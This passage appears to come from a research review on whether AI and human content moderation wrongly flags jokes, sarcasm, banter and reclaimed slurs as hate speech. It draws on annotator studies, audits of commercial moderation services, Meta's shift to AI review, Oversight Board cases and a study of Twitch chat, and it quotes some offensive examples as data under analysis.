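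Age affected the ratings most, but not in a simple way. Two people aged 18 to 24 gave "Still not as scary as autism" the top offensiveness rating, while most of those over 45 gave it the lowest. Giorgi and colleagues, by contrast, found that younger annotators were generally more lenient than older ones when rating hate speech.

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed that researchers mostly can't predict a person's label from their background. Across three datasets, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

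These results are compatible with real differences between groups. A person's label reflects how most people see the text, how their group tends to differ, and a large amount of individual variation. Averaging over many people cancels most of the individual variation and reveals the small difference between groups. A panel of five is too small for that, so making it more diverse would not by itself make its majority label reliable.

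### Whether insiders should decide

One response to the disagreement is to let people who know the community decide. The best argument for this is that the meaning of some words depends on local convention, which outsiders can't work out by thinking harder. Someone who doesn't know that a slur can be used in a friendly way will label that use hostile, and a panel of five such people will do so unanimously. The model's flag would then count as correct even though both the model and the panel were wrong.

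Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that models, like human outsiders, can misjudge what a community considers hateful. On posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 matched the American label 95% of the time but the Singaporean label only 87% of the time. Split votes within a country can't explain that gap. Naming Singapore in the prompt didn't help.

Outsiders can also be too lenient. One post in the same collection uses a British slur for Travellers to mock someone. Most annotators in Australia labelled it harmless, while most in each of the other four countries, including Britain, labelled it hate.

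However, insiders often disagree with one another, for example about reclaimed slurs. Even after Chance and colleagues merged two kinds of reclaimed use into one label, alpha for the n-word was −0.03, which means annotators agreed slightly less often than they would have by labeling at random. In interviews, annotators from the same community described different upbringings and different ideas about who may use the words. An insider's label is probably still better informed than an outsider's, but it can't represent the views of the whole community.

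It also has to be clear which insiders are meant. Ruth is the obvious choice for Owen's comment. On a forum where people trade racist jokes, the regulars know the conventions best but are also the most likely to call a racist joke harmless. The people the joke is about may know nothing of the forum, but they have at least as good a claim to judge the joke.

### Whether strict models catch real contempt

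The opposite view is that annotators label too few jokes as hate speech. Disparagement humour, which belittles a group, can express contempt while giving the speaker the excuse of joking. On this view, a strict model is sometimes right to label a joke as hate speech when most annotators do not.

One joke in the study by Lee and colleagues asks why "they" planted trees in Harlem and answers that it was for free public transport. It contains no slur or insult, so a reader has to know that Harlem is a historically Black neighbourhood and recognise the old racist comparison of Black people to monkeys. In four countries most annotators called the joke hate, but in South Africa most did not. If a dataset had used only the South African panel, a model's decision to flag the joke would have counted as a false positive. Similarly, a panel of older annotators would probably have labelled "Still not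 as scary as autism" as not hateful.

The coders in the study by Kumar and colleagues also sometimes agreed with GPT-4 rather than the human raters, but GPT-4 classified some toxic comments as acceptable humour, so it wasn't consistently stricter than the raters about jokes. A model can also be right for a poor reason. If it flags the Harlem joke because the word "Harlem" often appears near racist abuse, it may flag harmless jokes about Harlem too.

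Agreement among annotators does not measure whether jokes like this make an audience more tolerant of prejudice. Testing that would require experiments on people who hear the jokes.

This argument applies only to jokes that belittle a protected group, so it can't justify flagging Owen's remark about the toast or most other insults between friends. Sarcasm about immigrants or religion could well express contempt for a group, so a disputed flag there is weak evidence that the model misinterpreted the remark.

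### Flags that no annotator supported

A model's clearest errors are the comments it flags that every annotator found harmless. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025) report 37 such comments in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*. The three researchers used conversations from subreddits that Reddit had banned, and each labelled every comment by whether it inappropriately targeted a person or group. They gave the same task to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. Both the researchers and the model had the earlier part of the conversation, so missing context can't easily explain why their labels differed.

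The model flagged 75% of the comments, compared with 55% flagged by a majority of the researchers. The published figures imply that no researcher flagged about 77 of the comments, and that the model flagged nearly half of these. One comment the model flagged explains which version of the Boeing 747 serves as Air Force One. Another is a sarcastic reply to an insult: "Ouch, epic burn, my friend. How would I ever recover".

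Barbarestani and colleagues write that these errors often involved humour, sarcasm or colloquial language, and that the model may misclassify playful banter as targeting. This is close to the claim that jokes are over-flagged, and the objection about lost votes doesn't refute it. But they don't count how many of the 37 were jokes, and most of the wrongly flagged comments were neutral. Three colleagues who wrote the guidelines together can also agree more easily than strangers, and even they sometimes split over sarcasm, as with the reply "Well, you tried". The model is also very old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models.

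GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are somewhat newer models, were tested on the tweets that Lu and colleagues used. Of the 3,669 tweets that all five annotators had found harmless, GPT-4o flagged about 199 and GPT-3.5 flagged about 935. A sixth annotator might have agreed with some of those flags.

We can leave out each annotator in turn and check how often that person flagged tweets that the other four all found harmless. The annotators did so 10% of the time. Of the same tweets, GPT-4o flagged 7%, Claude 3.5 flagged 10%, Gemini 1.5 flagged 23% and GPT-3.5 flagged 28%. By this measure, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were no more likely than an ordinary annotator to flag such tweets, while Gemini 1.5 and GPT-3.5 were more than twice as likely. These figures are for offensive language, not hate speech, and nobody has sorted the tweets the annotators agreed on unanimously into jokes and plain remarks.

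Few of the other studies can be checked in this way. Becker and colleagues labelled 900 texts by hand to test GPT-5-mini, but those labels don't show how a larger panel would have split. Most of the German TikTok comments had only one human labeller. Metin and Keküllüoğlu's three annotators discussed their disagreements before settling on a label, so they may have initially disagreed about some of the 59 harmless sarcastic entries that GPT-4.1 flagged. If the researchers kept the original votes, they could recalculate the gap between sarcastic and plain entries using only entries that all three annotators had independently found harmless.

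That recalculation would also be biased. People disagree more about sarcasm than about plain speech, so dropping entries with split votes would remove more of the sarcastic ones and leave those that are unusually easy to recognise. If the gap remained, that would be strong evidence that GPT-4.1 misreads harmless sarcasm. If the gap disappeared, the model might still misread the harder cases, but the human labels wouldn't be enough to tell.

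## What is known from moderation systems in use

Outsiders usually can't see the jokes a platform wrongly removes or its decisions to remove them. A company could have people recheck a sample of its removals and count the jokes, but companies seldom publish such detailed results. The available evidence consists of an audit of commercial moderation services, conflicting statements from Meta and its employees, some appeals, and a very large study of chat on Twitch, a video game streaming site.

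### Five commercial services

Many websites send each comment to a commercial service that scores it for categories such as insults or hate. Each website chooses how high a score must be before it acts. *Lost in Moderation* tested five of these services between March and August 2024.

Google was the only developer that had disclosed using a large language model. Its Natural Language service ran on a version of PaLM 2 that had been trained further for moderation. Google's other service, Perspective, uses BERT models, which are smaller and older and learn the task from labelled comments instead of a prompt. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft had not disclosed what kind of model they used.

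The researchers used four collections that people had already labelled. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly open hostility, while ToxiGen and SBIC contain more implicit hate. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmless texts a service flagged, then the share of hateful texts it missed.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 7% / 52% | 13% / 25% |
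| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 39% / 36% | 50% / 22% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 6% / 33% | 9% / 53% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 16% / 64% | 32% / 42% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 1% / 75% | 22% / 55% |

(OpenAI's 33% for ToxiGen is probably a mistake, because the accuracy reported beside it implies about 54%.)

Every service flagged more than 40% of the harmless HateXplain posts. The reported accuracies imply that about 59% of the collection counted as hateful, which suggests that the researchers included posts labelled "offensive" in that class. The harmless posts that were flagged were therefore probably not just rude posts that fell short of hate speech.

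Google's service had the highest false positive rate on all four collections. Results from one service can't establish that language models in general flag too much, and a website could in principle reduce the false alarms by acting only on higher scores. That wouldn't have helped much on HateXplain, where Google's service scored a random hateful post above a random harmless one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the cut-off would have helped Perspective more on ToxiGen. It ranked such pairs correctly 83% of the time but missed three-quarters of the hate, so a lower cut-off would have caught more.

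About half the texts in these collections are hateful, so the services' precision would be much lower on an ordinary website.

### What the services reacted to

Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses from HateXplain and ToxiGen and assigned a cause to each. They could also see how much each word contributed to the score, which the team measured by hiding words and recording how the score changed. Their codes therefore rely less on guesswork than those of coders who see only the comment. The table gives the main causes of false positives as a percentage of each service's total.

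| Cause | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 6 |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16 | 12 | 35 | 9 | 16 |
| Slur used without hate | 16 | 13 | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| Criticism of hate, often quoting it | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Dialect | 7 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Reclaimed term | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Swearing | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
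| Attack on an unprotected target | 4 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Coder unsure | 10 | 13 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Coder thought it was hate | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 13 |

The table doesn't include jokes because the researchers took their categories from earlier work on hate speech detectors, and none of the categories for false positives concerned humour. They would have counted a friendly joke containing a slur under slurs, and a sarcastic remark about antisemites under criticism of hate. The audit therefore doesn't show whether harmless jokes were a common or rare cause of false positives.

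Implicit hate, including jokes and sarcasm, made up 19% to 28% of the hate speech each service missed, but the researchers didn't count the jokes separately.

The audit gives much clearer evidence about the effect of group names. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements. The researchers also swapped terms in sentences such as "Being gay is great", replacing "gay" with "straight". Across the services, terms for gay people raised the hate score of harmless sentences by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and Song's test did not include this kind of comparison with a dominant group. A harmless joke that names a group may therefore be close to the cut-off because of the name alone.

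### Meta's move to newer models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is making the largest publicly known shift from human to AI moderation. In March 2026, it announced that it would introduce "more advanced AI systems" for moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Meta wanted language models to do more than 90% of the review of some formats by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report described in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

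In its announcement, Meta claimed that the new systems can adapt to slang, code words and "niche subcultures", an ability needed to recognise banter, but it gave no test results for hate speech or humour. It reported that in tests the systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers with over 60% fewer mistakes.

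In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They said the systems have trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and often take down posts that Meta's rules allow (summarised in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations.

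Both accounts could be true. If human reviewers wrongly removed 100 posts, ten of them jokes, a system that made 13% fewer mistakes would wrongly remove 87. If 40 of those were jokes, the system would be better than the reviewers overall but would wrongly remove four times as many jokes.

Meta's figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the human reviewers were wrong. If they were wrong about 30% of their removals, a 13% improvement would still leave about 26% wrong. In the statement that Harrison Dupré quotes, Meta doesn't explain who decided which removals were mistakes. That matters for jokes because annotators often disagree about them.

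The employees gave examples of the problem but no count of wrongful removals, and they were also complaining about staff cuts. Some teams are half their former size, so fewer people are available to correct mistakes. Users could therefore be left with more wrongful removals even if the systems make no more of them than people did.

To settle the dispute, Meta would have to publish separate error rates for harmless jokes, reclaimed slurs and plain remarks, comparing its models and its human reviewers on the same posts. Neither Meta nor the employees have released such figures. In a 2026 decision, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation independently, was still urging the company to carry out an earlier recommendation that would make it possible to compare accuracy across languages and regions.

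### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Board's co-chairs responded to Meta's plan within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals but warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They urged Meta to publish its test results.

On 1 October 2026 the Board repeated the warning about humour in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a call for public comments on how companies should use language models in moderation. The Board's questions include how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, how to help models use context, and how outsiders should audit them. The Board plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

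The Oversight Board's warning is a judgement based on years of reviewing Meta's decisions, and it includes no error rates. It also doesn't specify whether the models flag too many jokes or miss too much hate. Trouble with coded language, for instance, mostly leads to missed hate. But the Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so its guidance could contain the first independent evidence of how that system handles humour, if Meta lets the Board publish any.

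The consultation response from CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, is mainly concerned with missed hate. It argues that humour and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless. It describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the words "6 million" and a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A model that treated the video as a joke would miss that it celebrates the Holocaust.

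### Appeals over satire and reclaimed words

The clearest case of a machine removing satire involved image-matching software, not a language model. In 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which the officers appear to be beating somebody. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and its software removed matching copies. According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

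The software only matched images, so it repeated one person's mistake about the cartoon on a large scale. A language model could cause a similar problem by mislabelling every joke of a certain kind in the same way. The appeals also show that a company can have good evidence of an error and still not correct the system that causes it.

Meta has wrongly removed other satire, including an invented social media thread about Elon Musk (Oversight Board, *Elon Musk Satire*, 2024). In a case about an edited image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz, the Oversight Board (2024) warned that Meta was enforcing its bullying policy too strictly against political satire.

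Meta has repeatedly made mistakes with reclaimed slurs, although its rules allow people to use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way. In *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025), Meta admits it wrongly removed a post in which a drag performer used a form of a slur for gay men to jokingly call themselves a kind of "martyr". The Advocate reported that the Oversight Board criticised Meta's "repeated errors" in applying the exception for reclaimed slurs after a similar removal in Brazil. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five more such cases, which the Board decided together in June 2026. One involved a podcast clip in which a Greek drag queen used a slur about themselves.

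Judging whether a word is an insult sometimes requires information other than the speaker's identity. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* concerns a video about Udaiya Chamar, a figure in the resistance to British rule. "Chamar" has long been an insult against Dalits, the people at the bottom of India's caste system, but many Dalits now use it with pride. To interpret the word correctly here, a reader needs to know some history or at least notice that it is part of a name.

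These cases show that Meta removes harmless satire and reclaimed slurs, but they don't show that language models are responsible. Most of them predate the 2026 change. They also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because the Board hears only a few of the disputes that users bring to it, and many users never appeal. Meta also makes the opposite mistake of leaving hate speech up. In *Stop "Algospeak" Including Emojis Used for Hate Speech*, the Board overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to express hate, and recommended that Meta check the training data of its automated systems.

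### Twenty million messages from Twitch

Researchers also use language models to measure toxicity in online communities without removing any messages. In *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*, Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) used Microsoft's Phi-4 to label about 20.2 million messages from the chats of 4,452 video game streams. They chose Phi-4 partly because it is less likely than some models to refuse to process abuse. The prompt contained Twitch's definitions of harmful messages and the previous ten seconds of chat, but no labelled examples.

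Phi-4 flagged about 473,000 messages, a little over 2% of the total. Bullying was the main label for 61% of these, and discrimination, the category closest to hate speech, for 12%. Twitch defines bullying as "name-calling, insults, or antagonization", with no exception for play. Phi-4 labelled "bro you are the most useless supp ever" as bullying ("supp" means a player in a supporting role). A stranger might mean this cruelly, but a friend could easily be joking. Owen's "You absolute muppet" would also be bullying under Twitch's definition, so a model could follow its instructions correctly and still label banter as abuse.

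To check Phi-4's labels on Twitch messages, three game researchers labelled 100 of the messages without seeing the model's labels. The sample apparently consisted of 50 messages that Phi-4 had labelled toxic and 50 it had labelled harmless. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.53 between the model and a person and 0.55 between two people. Fuchs and colleagues conclude that the model is about as reliable as a human labeller.

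That conclusion is reasonable for the 100 messages but doesn't apply to the whole chat. With half the sample flagged, a kappa of 0.53 means the model and an average rater disagreed on about 23 messages. The paper doesn't report how many of these were false positives. If all of them were, nearly half the model's flags were wrong and only a little over 1% of the chat was toxic. Missed toxic messages would change that percentage even more. If the 50 unflagged messages were a random sample, each one represents about 395,000 others, so a single toxic message among them would imply that the model missed nearly as many toxic messages as it flagged in total.

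In a second check, Phi-4 had an F1 score of 94.5% on 5,000 messages from TextDetox, a collection of general online language. This was slightly better than the score of a classifier trained for the task. The messages came without surrounding conversation, so the score doesn't measure how well the model classifies teasing among people watching a game.

The raters also sorted the toxic messages by type. In 31% of the disagreements about type, Phi-4 chose "bullying" where a person chose "profanity". In another 16%, it chose "aggression" where a person chose "bullying". In the first kind, the model treated a message as an attack on somebody when the person considered it only swearing. Zampieri and colleagues' simple classifier made the same mistake on untargeted tweets. Fuchs and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to Twitch's overlapping categories, which is probably right, since the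 raters agreed with one another even less than with the model.

Phi-4 flagged so few messages overall that it can't have flagged ordinary messages very often. But it could have flagged a large share of the trash talk (the boasts and insults players exchange as part of a game). This would distort comparisons between communities. Suppose 1% of messages in each of two chats are real abuse, and a model catches all of it. Trash talk makes up 2% of the first chat and 10% of the second, and the model flags a fifth of the trash talk in each. The first chat would appear 1.4% toxic and the second 3%, although both contain the same proportion of abuse.

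Phi-4 flagged 3.3% of chat messages on League of Legends streams as toxic, 2.0% on Counter-Strike streams and 0.7% on Minecraft streams. The highest rate was 4.0%, for Red Dead Redemption 2, a single-player game about outlaws. "Aggression" was the main label for 34% of the toxic messages in single-player shooting games, compared with 12% in multiplayer ones. Some viewers of the single-player games may have been telling the streamer to shoot a character. Phi-4 processed only the chat, not the game, so it would have had trouble telling such advice from a threat.

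Fuchs and colleagues argue that the remaining errors are rare and unlikely to affect the overall patterns in so large a collection. But a tendency to flag trash talk would not cancel out across a large collection as random errors do. It would raise the rate most in the communities where trash talk is most common.

They also suggest that Twitch needs better moderation, because all these messages had passed its filters and human moderators. Some probably should have been removed, but a channel's moderators often know the regular viewers and may have left some insults up because they recognised them as banter.
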